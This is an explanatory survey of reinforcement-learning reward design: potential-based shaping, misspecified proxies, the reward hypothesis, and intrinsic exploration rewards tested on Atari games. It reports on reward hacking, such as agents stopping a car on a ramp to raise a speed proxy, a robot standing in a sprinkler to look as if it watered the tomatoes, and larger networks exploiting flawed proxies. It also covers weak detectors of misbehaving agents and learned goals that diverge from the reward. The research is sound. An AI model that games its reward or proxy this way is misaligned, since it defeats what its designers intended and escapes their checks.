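*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows exactly what shaping changes in Q-learning when it leaves the best policy alone. Q-learning keeps a table with an estimated return, Q(s, a), for every action a in every state s. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate part of the way towards the task reward r plus the discounted value of the best next action.

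Imagine two such agents. The first receives shaping rewards, and its table starts at zero. The second receives no shaping rewards, but every entry for state s in its table starts at φ(s). Suppose both go through the same experiences and have so far changed their tables by the same amounts, so that each of the second agent's entries is still higher by φ(s). The first agent's error on the next step is

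r + γφ(s') − φ(s) + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)

where the maximum is over the next action a'. The second agent's error, written in terms of the first agent's table, is

r + γ[max Q(s', a') + φ(s')] − [Q(s, a) + φ(s)]

Multiplying out the brackets gives the same expression, so both agents change their tables by the same amount again. The two tables always differ by φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so the difference doesn't affect which action looks best or how often an agent picks a worse one under the usual rules for exploring. Wiewiora adds that the result extends to related algorithms such as Sarsa, which Randløv and Alstrøm used for the bicycle.

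A potential is therefore a first guess at how good each state is, which the agent corrects with experience. Shaping of this kind can speed up or slow down learning, but it doesn't change which behavior is optimal. Wiewiora notes that in tasks where the agent has to find a goal, estimates that start too low can make the time to first reach the goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If the estimates start too high and the environment has no randomness, that time grows only polynomially. An agent with high initial estimates keeps trying new actions because every action it tries turns out worse than it expected.

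The best potential would be V\*(s), the return of the best policy from each state. In the corridor, V\* is 0.9ᵈ⁻¹ at a distance of d squares from the dock. Five squares away, the extra reward is 0 for a step forward, −0.07 for waiting and −0.12 for a step back. The robot can tell good moves from bad ones before it reaches the dock. A designer who knew V\* would already have solved the task, so in practice the potential has to be an approximation.

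Klassen explains two approximations that Ng and colleagues tested. On a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move succeeds with probability 0.8, they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. A square 16 steps away gets a potential of −20, roughly the total reward the agent would collect on its way to the goal. In a second task, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. They assumed that each of the five stages takes about equally long and estimated the total number of steps, t. After n flags, the potential is −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5. If t is 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag.

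### How much data can shaping save?

The 1999 theorem shows that potential-based shaping is safe, but not how much it helps. Gupta and colleagues studied how much a designer's knowledge can help an algorithm that counts how often it has tried each action and adds a bonus for rarely tried ones. The designer supplies a rough estimate Ṽ(s) of the best return from each state, and a factor β large enough that the true value V\*(s) is never more than βṼ(s). The algorithm uses the estimate to shrink the exploration bonus where there is little to gain, and caps its own estimate for each state at βṼ(s). Unlike potential-based shaping, it doesn't add γφ(s') − φ(s) to the reward.

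This ceiling allows the agent to ignore parts of the environment. Suppose it stands at a junction where the best route, to the right, is worth 0.8, and the designer's estimate for the room on the left is 0.3. With β = 1.5, the room cannot be worth more than 0.45, so after a limited number of visits the agent stops going left and stops exploring anything it can reach only through that room. With β = 3, the ceiling is 0.9, which is higher than 0.8, so the agent can no longer rule out the room based on the designer's estimate.

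Gupta and colleagues proved a bound on regret, which is the total return that the agent loses during learning compared with the best policy. Over T episodes of H steps each, the main term of the bound is proportional, apart from logarithmic factors, to

Hβ Ṽmax √(S × A × T)

where Ṽmax is the highest estimate, A is the number of actions and S counts only the states that the estimate cannot rule out. Without the estimate, H² replaces HβṼmax and S includes every state. The formula implies that the number of episodes needed to bring the average loss down to a given level grows in proportion to S. If an agent starts in the middle of a maze and the estimate rules out the half without the goal, this part of the bound on the number of episodes halves as well.

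In simulations on three small mazes, the agent with the estimate learned with less regret than the one without it. The benefit was largest in a corridor where the agent started in the middle and the goal lay at one end. It was much smaller in a corridor with only one way to go, where there was little to rule out. Moderate errors in the estimate (β of 1.2 or 1.5) made little difference, but very large ones slowed learning, especially where only a few paths led to the goal. The researchers produced these estimates by multiplying the true values by random factors, so the experiments show how much a good estimate helps but not how often designers have one.

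*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) summarises an older explanation of the benefit, from Laud and DeJong (2003). It is based on the "reward horizon", the number of decisions between an action and a reward that gives the agent information about that action. If shaping makes this horizon short, learning time depends on the size of a critical region of the environment rather than the size of the whole environment. Both analyses suggest that shaping helps most when it keeps the agent out of large irrelevant areas.

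### Episodes that end

The cancellation leaves the term γⁿφ(sₙ), which disappears if the task goes on forever. But most training episodes end, and the agent's actions affect which state they end in. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which the leftover term changes the best policy. From a state with potential 0, an agent can move to one of two final states. One has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards are 900 and 109, so the agent prefers the state with no task reward. The same happens for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

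Grześ shows that the fix is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. In the example, the shaped rewards then become 0 and 100. An earlier proposal, to give no shaping reward on the last step, doesn't work in general because the same difference in potential can occur one step before the end.

A time limit also ends an episode. Suppose the designer of the corridor robot uses the number of squares covered as the potential, which rises from 0 at the start to 9 just before the dock. The designer sets the potential of the dock to zero, but leaves the other squares unchanged when an episode times out after 20 steps. A robot that docks on the tenth step gets a return of 0.39. A robot that stops one square short of the dock and waits for the time limit gets 0.9²⁰ × 9, or about 1.09. To remove this incentive, the designer has to treat the potential as zero on whatever square the robot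 occupies at the time limit, though the square can keep its usual potential before then.

### Agents that never reach the best policy

A potential-based reward cannot change which policy is best, but it can change what an agent does if training stops before the agent finds that policy. Suppose a designer mistakenly gives high potentials to the states in a dead end. The agent will explore the dead end first. With enough experience it will correct the mistake, as it would correct any bad initial estimate. If training ends before then, the agent may still be heading into the dead end.

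Large neural networks make the effect of shaping harder to predict. Wiewiora's proof applies to agents that store a separate value for each state and action, but a network's estimates for different states affect one another. Bahrpeyma cites 2025 experiments in which Müller and Kudenko added the same constant to all potentials and found that shaping worked better. In theory, the constant changes every policy's return equally, so it should not affect which policy is best. It may help because it acts like a change in the agent's initial estimates, which affects how much the agent explores.

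### Potentials that change during training

The 1999 theorem assumes that the potentials stay fixed, but what a designer or an agent knows about the task may improve during training. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the potentials can change if each one enters the sum at the right moment. If φₖ is the potential at step k, the shaping reward is

F = γφₖ₊₁(s') − φₖ(s)

The agent uses the old potential for the state it leaves and the new potential for the state it enters. The next step subtracts that new potential, so the terms still cancel, and the extra rewards total minus the starting state's first potential. The usual conditions on how episodes end and the size of the potentials still apply.

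Many designers want to fade out the shaping reward as the agent improves, but this is easy to get wrong. In the loop from A to B to C, suppose the weight on shaping is 1 for the first move, 0.5 for the second and 0.25 for the third. If the designer multiplies the shaping rewards by these weights, the discounted rewards for one lap sum to 0.9 + 0.36 − 0.405 = 0.855, because the penalty for returning to A is scaled down more than the earlier rewards. If the designer instead multiplies each state's potential by the weight for the move out of that state, and uses the same value when the agent arrives and when it leaves, the three discounted rewards are 0.45, −0.045 and −0.405, which sum to zero.

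Many algorithms have a similar problem because they save past moves and train on them again later, when the potentials may have changed. Bahrpeyma warns that the cancellation fails if a program updates the potential of the state the agent entered but keeps the old one for the state it left. Using the latest potentials for both states restores the correct form. Even then, each update of the potentials slightly changes the problem the agent has to solve, and the theorem doesn't cover how this affects a neural network's learning.

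Dynamic potential-based advice, a method from 2015, was meant to turn any advice into a changing potential without affecting the best policy. Researchers later found a flaw in the mathematical argument, and Bahrpeyma now lists the method among those not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

The same review compares 21 methods that add a shaping reward and revise it during training. Six of them provably preserve the best policies in at least one setting, and all six take their potentials or corrections from the agent's own experience, such as its current value estimates. Some use potentials that depend on what the agent knows instead of where it is. Another six, none of which provably preserves the best policies, adjust the shaping reward by measuring how well the agent does at the task, so they can detect when shaping is doing harm.

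Bahrpeyma chose the methods as representative examples, so the gap may partly reflect the selection, and the theory doesn't rule out a method with both properties. The review suggests learning the potential instead of the reward. A program could use knowledge from any source, including measured performance, as long as that knowledge reaches the agent only through differences in potential. Müller and Kudenko (2026) learn a potential this way, using a vision-language model to pick the better attempt in each pair. Their program recalculates the stored rewards whenever the potential changes, so their agent also has to learn from a reward that keeps changing.

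## Why does writing rewards by hand not scale to complex tasks?

Potential-based shaping protects a task reward that is already correct, but someone still has to write that reward. This gets harder as tasks get more complex, for several reasons that people often conflate even though their evidence and remedies differ. Every new task takes more work, and sensors may not record whether the agent succeeded. Reward terms that work alone can fail when combined, and capable agents exploit mistakes in the reward that weaker agents never find. There are also goals that no ordinary reward function can express.

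### The labour of writing a reward for every task

Mathewson separates "the RL problem", how to maximise a given reward, from "the reward problem", where the reward comes from. In a game, the program that runs the world also computes the score. "But, we do not program the world," Mathewson writes. If every new task in a home or an office needs its own reward function, agents can learn only the tasks for which somebody has written one.

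In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the AI researcher Richard Sutton argued that building human ways of thinking into AI systems does not work in the long run. Mathewson wants researchers to apply this lesson to rewards and stop writing them by hand.

The lesson applies better to rewards that guide an agent towards a goal than to rewards that express what people want. OpenAI Five's rewards for gold and experience guide it towards winning, but an agent trained only on wins and losses still learned to play fairly well. More computation can replace this kind of guidance, but a cleaning robot cannot use it to work out whether its owner minds a scuffed wall. Mathewson accepts that people will keep supplying rewards, and would like better ways to collect their judgements, such as asking them to rank an agent's attempts.

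The labour of designing rewards by hand is manageable for a single valuable task. The Gran Turismo team, for example, could tune its reward weights for each track. But this labour is a serious obstacle for an agent that should handle thousands of tasks. Developers of language models now face the same problem when they pay for new tasks with automatic checks.

### Success that no sensor records

A hand-written reward function can use only what the agent's sensors or logs record. *Correlated Proxies* gives the example of a self-driving car, whose reward would have to cover arrival time, passenger comfort, traffic laws and much else. Many of these are hard to measure reliably, so designers use a *proxy* instead, which is easier to measure and usually correlates with the real goal. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, mention recommender systems, whose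 engineers may care about users' well-being but reward clicks or viewing time, which they can count.

*Correlated Proxies* includes a small test case in which a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy reward also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. A robot trained on this proxy scored 2.35 on the true reward, compared with 5.86 for the ordinary baseline policy.

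More careful programming would not help if a watered tomato and one that only looks watered produce the same input. The designer would need another sensor, such as a soil probe, or a person to check. If the task metric relies on the same faulty input, the designer may not notice that the robot has failed.

### Terms that work alone and fail together

Skalse and colleagues describe a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 2. The designer ignores these differences and gives a reward of 1 per room. This does no harm, because any two clean rooms are worth at least 2.5 to the owner, more than any single room. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the same reward function gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning the kitchen alone. Whether a designer can safely leave out a detail therefore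 depends on how much the owner values everything else.

Real reward functions have more parts. Testing every combination of three values for each of the 17 weights in the humanoid reward described earlier would take about 129 million training runs. Designers can test only a few combinations, usually in one set-up, and Booth and colleagues' experiments showed that the results can carry over poorly to another.

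*Expectation Alignment* (2024) traces part of the problem to the designer's beliefs. A designer chooses a reward function by imagining how the agent will respond, and may be wrong about what the agent can do or fail to think through the consequences. Sometimes no single reward function produces the expected behaviour both in the world the designer imagines and in the world where the agent acts.

### More capable agents, worse results

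Pan and colleagues tested whether flawed rewards do more damage as agents become more capable. In four simulated environments, agents controlled cars in traffic, set social distancing rules during an epidemic, gave insulin to a patient with diabetes, or played the Atari game Riverraid. For each environment, the researchers wrote a true reward and one or more flawed proxies, making nine proxies in total. They trained neural networks of different sizes on the proxies and scored them on the true rewards. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

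| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No drop |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Sudden drop |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Sudden drop |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Sudden drop |
| Epidemic | Cost to health too small | No drop |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Sudden drop |
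| Riverraid | Smooth movement counts for too little | No drop |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No drop |
| Diabetes | Health risk in place of cost of treatment | Drop, but not sudden |

When the reward measured average speed instead of commuting time, smaller networks let their car merge onto the motorway, which slowed the traffic there slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, as in the earlier example of reward hacking. Stopping the car can increase the reward. Suppose 21 cars would drive at 90 km/h if one of them merged, but the other 20 could drive at 100 km/h if it stayed put. Stopping that car raises the average speed from 90 to about 95 km/h, but its passengers never arrive.

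A designer who extrapolated from the smaller networks would have had no warning of this change. Pan and colleagues also tried to spot misbehaving agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Each method they tested had at least one task on which it ranked a bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Training time mattered as well as network size. In Riverraid, larger networks did no harm, but longer training on the proxy reward that undervalued smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

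Wrong weights caused a drop in one of four cases, while measuring the wrong things, or measuring them in too small an area, caused a drop in four of five. Nine hand-picked proxies cannot establish a general rate, but they suggest that deciding what to measure matters more than fine-tuning the weights.

Some of these failures also depend on whose goal counts as the true one. In the epidemic task, the larger network kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low by acting early. It scored worse because the true reward included a political penalty for imposing restrictions before the public could see an outbreak. In the diabetes task, larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which counted as a failure because the true reward measured the financial cost to a patient with little money. *Correlated Proxies* later roughly reversed these roles in a diabetes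 simulation, with health as the true reward and the cost of insulin included in the proxy.

A proxy can fail in this way even when it is mostly right. In most of Pan and colleagues' environments, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, even for fully trained agents. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) explains the effect for language models by splitting the reward into two parts:

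r = αq + (1 − α)s

Suppose the reward is αq + (1 − α)s, where q measures how acceptable an answer is, s measures an irrelevant feature that also earns reward, and α is the weight on quality. If α is 0.8, a good answer with q = 0.9 and s = 0.1 earns 0.74, while a worse answer with q = 0.7 and s = 1 earns 0.76. If answers of the second kind are rare, a weak search will probably miss them and select the good answer, but a stronger search will find one and select it instead.

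### When is it safe to maximise a proxy?

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy *unhackable* if it meets the strict condition described earlier, that raising its return can never lower the true return. Consider three policies, A, B and C, and a proxy whose only fault is that it does not distinguish B from C:

| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
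| A or C, by coin toss | 5 | 5 |

If the agent can choose only A, B or C, the proxy is unhackable. But once the agent can toss a coin between A and C, switching from B to the coin toss raises the proxy return from 0 to 5 and lowers the true return from 6 to 5.

The agent could also use a biased coin. To rule out every such switch, B's proxy return would have to lie 60% of the way from C's to A's, as its true return does. The same reasoning applies to every other policy, so the proxy has to be the true reward in different units. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result, at greater length, for agents that randomise at each step instead of picking a whole policy by chance. A proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same return. This remains true when only policies that score close to the maximum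 on the proxy are considered. But if the set of policies is finite, there is always some unhackable proxy that does not rank them exactly as the true reward does.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict", and that a hackable proxy does not always lead to hacking. Under their definition, a reward for washing dishes is hackable if some policy neglects the dishes and solves climate change, but an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find that policy.

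The definition in *Correlated Proxies* is easier to satisfy because it counts a result as hacking only if it is worse than that of an ordinary starting policy, or *base policy*. Laidlaw explained in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (2025) that the base policy can represent the behaviour the designer had in mind when writing the reward. The definition covers only proxies that correlate positively with the true reward in the situations the base policy produces.

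This definition leads to a way of preventing hacking. If r is the correlation, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the reward under that policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the new policy's situations and actions differ from the base policy's, and it rises steeply when the agent seeks out ones that are rare under the base policy. Suppose r is 0.8 and there are only two situations. If the agent spends half its time in a situation that takes up 10% of the base policy's time, χ² is about 1.8, and any proxy gain above 0.8 guarantees a true improvement. If that situation takes up only 1% of the base policy's time, χ² is about 24, and the proxy gain has to exceed 2.95 for the same guarantee.

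The designer can therefore subtract a penalty based on χ² from the proxy during training. Developers who train language models on human judgements already use a similar penalty, the KL divergence, which compares the trained policy's actions with the base policy's at each step. This penalty can miss small changes that add up over time. In the diabetes task, an agent that gives slightly less insulin at each step chooses almost the same actions as the base policy, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

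*Correlated Proxies* reports these median scores on the true reward:

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Diabetes (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
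| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested |

Both penalties prevented the worst failures. But the table shows each one at the best of several strengths, and a designer who cannot measure the true reward would have trouble finding that strength. Staying close to the base policy also limits what the agent can achieve. In the epidemic, the χ² penalty gave only about a tenth of the improvement from training on the true reward. The method also needs a decent base policy, which may not exist for a new task.

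### Goals that no reward function can express

So far, we have assumed that the true goal is itself a reward function, even if the designer cannot measure it or write it down correctly. The *reward hypothesis*, which Sutton put forward in 2004, claims that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of rewards, where each reward is a single number.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when this is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories of what the agent observes and does, including histories that depend on chance. They ask when a *Markov* reward function, which considers only the latest observation and action, can represent those preferences. It can do so if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

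| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two outcomes, the designer prefers one or is indifferent |
| Transitivity | Preferences never go round in a circle |
| Independence | Anyone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to one for a banana or chocolate |
| Continuity | If a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some gamble on the other two is exactly as good as the banana |
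| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same step before two histories may shrink the difference in value between them, by that step's discount factor, but cannot reverse it |

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. Some sensible goals violate the axioms. Suppose a taxi company wants the fastest possible service but limits average energy use. Whether a fast, wasteful trip is acceptable then depends on how economical the other trips are, which violates the independence axiom. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a reward function cannot represent values that a person considers incomparable.

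Rewards can't express some other goals because the agent's state leaves out part of the past. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies what reward functions can express when the task is a set of acceptable policies or a ranking. In one example, a robot has to go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise, and its state is the square it occupies. If a reward function made both policies best, a clockwise move would have to be a best action in every square on the route, because the clockwise policy visits them all, and so would an anticlockwise move. The robot could then turn round anywhere without losing any return, so shuttling between two squares would be just as good as completing the circuit. Therefore, no reward based only on squares and actions makes exactly the two intended policies best.

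The designer can solve this by adding the direction of the last move to the state and rewarding the robot for continuing in that direction. Bowling and colleagues describe the same remedy for some attitudes to risk. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation in the total strongly enough, it will choose the opposite number, so the total is always 1. A Markov reward can express this goal only if the state includes the first number.

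Such cases are not rare among artificial tasks. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and under nearly all conditions some sets had no matching reward function. In Skalse and colleagues' smallest example, which has two states and two actions, reward functions can produce only 12 of the 24 strict rankings of the four non-random policies. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that reward machines, which track what has happened so far, can express some rankings that Markov rewards cannot. Temporal logic formulas can too, but they cannot express some rankings that Markov rewards can.

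Limits on what reward functions can express probably matter much less than the other difficulties. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that a reward function can make any single non-random policy best by giving 1 for the action that policy would take and −1 for any other. But only a designer who already knew the right action in every state could write such a reward. In all nine of Pan and colleagues' cases, an ordinary reward function expressed the true goal, and the failures came from training on a different one.

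### Is a simple reward enough?

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) are much more optimistic about reward in *Reward is enough*. They propose that intelligence and its abilities, such as perception, language and social skills, all serve to maximise reward. A simple goal in a complex environment may require many skills, so the designer need not reward each one separately. AlphaGo is good evidence for this. Its reward recorded only wins and losses, yet it learned strategy good enough to beat the best human players.

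The rules of Go define success, and a program can apply them exactly. The agent has no sensor to fool, and winning is exactly what the designers wanted. Go therefore shows that hand-written rewards can work for very complex behaviour when the goal is simple. Problems with measurement and conflicting reward terms arise when the goal itself is complex, such as driving considerately or being a useful assistant.

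In *Reward is not enough*, one of the direct replies to *Reward is enough*, Glukhov (2022) argues that maximising reward cannot explain abilities such as language and perception, and compares the idea that it can to radical behaviourism. This dispute is about the nature of intelligence, and even if the hypothesis in *Reward is enough* is true, a designer still has to work out which reward to write.

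Silver and Sutton addressed that problem in a 2025 essay on what they call the "era of experience". They want rewards to be based on the measurable effects of an agent's actions on the world, rather than on people's judgements of those actions in advance. Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, quotes their suggestion that a neural network could compute the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. Such a network might help a user get fitter by rewarding changes in heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and adjust the weights if the user complains of exhaustion.

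This would save much of the work of writing rewards, and it might correct poor weights. But heart rate and step counts are still proxies, and a capable agent may find ways to improve them without improving the user's health. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* (2025), Silver and Sutton expect agents in the real world to learn to recognise unintended consequences and adjust. User feedback can help with this only if users notice the harm early enough.

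Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, makes a more basic objection. Choosing flexibly among the reward functions that the network could produce does not help if they all lead to dangerous behaviour. Byrnes calls such a set of options "a 100-dimensional snake pit". The objection depends on the claim that all the options are bad, which Byrnes supports with arguments rather than experiments.

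Byrnes thinks researchers study how to maximise rewards but neglect what the rewards should be. A 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning might spend a few paragraphs on choosing the reward function and the rest on algorithms. Yet a tiny change to the reward can completely change the result. If a designer swaps the rewards for winning and losing a board game, the same algorithm will train an agent that is very good at losing.

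Researchers have not entirely neglected reward design, as the studies of hackable proxies and badly designed driving rewards show. But most of these studies judge rewards against a goal that the researchers can already state. Byrnes wants to know what code would lead a very capable agent to care about people's welfare, even when nobody can check what it does.

Byrnes, like Alex Turner in *Reward is not the optimization target*, distinguishes the reward function from the agent's goals. The two may differ, especially in situations that did not come up in training. An agent can therefore fail without reward hacking, by learning to pursue something other than what the reward function scores.

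Byrnes's example of learned goals differing from the reward is a person who refuses an addictive drug. The brain's reward system would respond strongly to the drug, but the person has learned to value other things and avoids it. Some people with an alcohol addiction take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, and so change their own rewards to fit their goals. This is usually good in people, but a designer who relied on reward to control an AI system would have more reason to worry if the system did the same. Researchers have found such differences in AI systems too, but Byrnes considers the human cases clearer.

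## What do intrinsic rewards pay an agent for, and when do they help it explore?

Shaping rewards can lead an agent to a sparse reward if the designer knows roughly where the goal is. Designers can use intrinsic rewards when they don't know where it is, or don't want to write new shaping rewards for every task. An agent can receive intrinsic rewards for reaching an unfamiliar state, failing to predict what happens next or having many options open, among other things.

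### The key in Montezuma's Revenge

Researchers have tested many of these methods on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists what a player must do to score the first points: climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, climb down another ladder, walk left, jump to avoid an enemy, and climb a third ladder to a golden key. All this happens in the first of 24 rooms. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning agent, scored 0 after training for 200 million frames (screen images). It explored with the *ε-greedy* rule, which picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimated return.

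*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that a random agent finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. Stronger learning algorithms can build on these rare successes. Several reach about 2,500 points without any exploration bonus, so a bonus on this game should be judged against that score rather than against 0.

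The idea of rewarding exploration for its own sake comes from psychology. In the 1950s, some psychologists proposed a drive to explore and handle things, and in 1960 Daniel Berlyne proposed that people look for a balance between the new and the familiar. In 1991, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed similar rewards for learning programs. One version rewarded a program for errors in its predictions about its environment, and another for improving those predictions.

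Most later methods add the intrinsic reward to the task reward at every step:

r = r(task) + β × r(intrinsic)

The weight β sets how much exploration counts beside the task.

### Visit counts and pseudo-counts

The usual visit-count bonus depends on N, the number of times the agent has tried an action in a state:

β/√N

The agent earns a bonus of β on its first visit, β/2 on its fourth and β/10 on its hundredth. The bonus is divided by the square root of the visit count because uncertainty about an average of N observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

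Counting works for a robot in a corridor of ten squares. It fails on Atari screens, because an enemy that has moved slightly makes a new image, and almost every image then has a count of zero. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, therefore replaced the count with a *pseudo-count*. They train a density model, which estimates how probable each image is, given the images seen so far. Let ρ be the probability of an image before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability after the model has trained on it once more. The pseudo-count is

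N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose the model keeps a tally of images, and one image has come up twice in 100 frames. Then ρ is 2/100, ρ′ is 3/101, and the formula gives exactly 2. A model that generalises also gives some probability to new images that resemble old ones, so their pseudo-counts are above zero. If one more appearance of an image barely changes its probability, the model has already learned the image well and the pseudo-count is high.

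Bellemare and colleagues tested pseudo-counts on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was close to zero at the first crossing and grew with further crossings, even though the cars were in different places each time. It stayed well below the true count, which reached 1,285, so pseudo-counts are better at ranking states by familiarity than at counting visits.

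The density model must not assign an image a lower probability after training on it, because the pseudo-count would then be negative. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which used a stronger neural network as the density model, adds that the theory requires the model to learn more slowly over time.

### Rewards for prediction errors

An agent can also estimate novelty from its own mistakes. It trains a model to predict the result of each action, and the size of the error becomes the reward. Predicting every pixel works badly, because small irrelevant details can dominate the error. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues proposed the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which first compresses each image s into a short list of features, φ(s). It has two further parts:

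- An inverse model guesses which action the agent took from the features before and after it. Training on this task shapes the features.
- A forward model predicts the next features, φ̂(s′), from the current features and the action.

The reward is the forward model's squared error:

‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

The features only have to identify the agent's action, so they tend to leave out things like clouds drifting in the background. They may also leave out things that matter but that the agent can't immediately affect.

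Burda and colleagues found a simpler prediction task, which they call *random network distillation*. They take a neural network f with random weights and never train it. A second network, f̂, learns to copy its output on the states the agent visits. The reward is the copying error:

‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

The output of f means nothing in itself, but f̂ copies it well on states like those it has trained on and badly on others, so the error measures how unfamiliar a state is. To test this, the researchers trained f̂ on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros, with varying numbers of examples of another digit. The more examples of the other digit it had trained on, the smaller its error was on new images of that digit.

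### Rewards for learning, control and variety

*Learning progress* is the fall in the prediction error for some event after a new observation:

eₙ − eₙ₊₁

An event that the agent has mastered gives no reward, and neither does one that it cannot learn to predict.

*Information gain* measures learning as a fall in uncertainty. The agent keeps a probability distribution over θ, the possible rules of its environment, and updates it after each step. The reward is

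H[p(θ)] − H[p(θ | s, a, s′)]

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose an agent thinks a door is equally likely to be locked or unlocked. Trying the handle once gains one bit of information, and trying it again gains nothing. An agent that knows a coin is fair cannot predict the next toss, but it also learns nothing about the coin from seeing the result.

Calculating exact information gain usually takes too much computation. One substitute is to train several models and reward the agent where their predictions differ. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) expresses this disagreement as the average squared distance of each prediction from the mean. For the fair coin, all the models eventually predict a 50% chance of heads, so the reward disappears.

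*Empowerment* rewards an agent for being where its actions make a difference. It is the mutual information between the action and the next state:

I(s′; a | s)

In the middle of a corridor, a robot that can go forward, go back or wait has three possible next squares, so its empowerment is at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. When its back is to a wall, going back and waiting have the same result, so the maximum falls to 1 bit. Calculating empowerment over more steps takes more computation.

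Skill discovery rewards an agent for behaving in distinguishable ways. In the 2018 method DIAYN, short for "Diversity is all you need", the agent receives a random skill number z at the start of each episode. A classifier q then tries to guess the number from the states that the agent visits, and the reward is

log q(z | s) − log p(z)

With eight equally likely skills, the agent gets a reward of 0 in a state where the classifier does no better than chance at identifying the skill. In a state where the classifier gives the right skill a probability of 90%, the reward is log₂(0.9 × 8), or about 2.85 bits. The agent therefore learns to visit different states for each skill. A designer can later pick a skill that happens to suit a task.

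None of these rewards depends on the task. They also differ in what else they leave out:

| Intrinsic reward | What the agent has to compute | What the reward ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Visit count | A count for every state and action | Similarity between states |
| Pseudo-count | A density model, before and after each update | The order in which states occur |
| Prediction error in learned features | Features, an inverse model and a forward model | Whether an error comes from ignorance or from chance |
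| Random network distillation | One fixed network and one trained network | How actions lead from one state to the next |
| Learning progress | Prediction errors before and after an update | How large the remaining error is |
| Information gain | A distribution over possible environments | Anything the agent's models leave out |
| Empowerment | The likely results of each action | Whether the state is new |
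| Skill discovery (DIAYN) | A classifier that recognises skills | How large the differences between skills are |

### From 15 rooms to the world record

Bellemare and colleagues gave a DQN-based agent a pseudo-count bonus with β = 0.05. Within 50 million frames, the agent learned to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames. Most earlier agents had averaged close to zero.

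Two years later, random network distillation passed the average human score. Burda and colleagues reported these mean scores at the end of training for six games with sparse rewards. The "forward model" agent is the same as theirs except that it earns its bonus for errors in predicting the next state.

| Game | No bonus | Forward model | Random network distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
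| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
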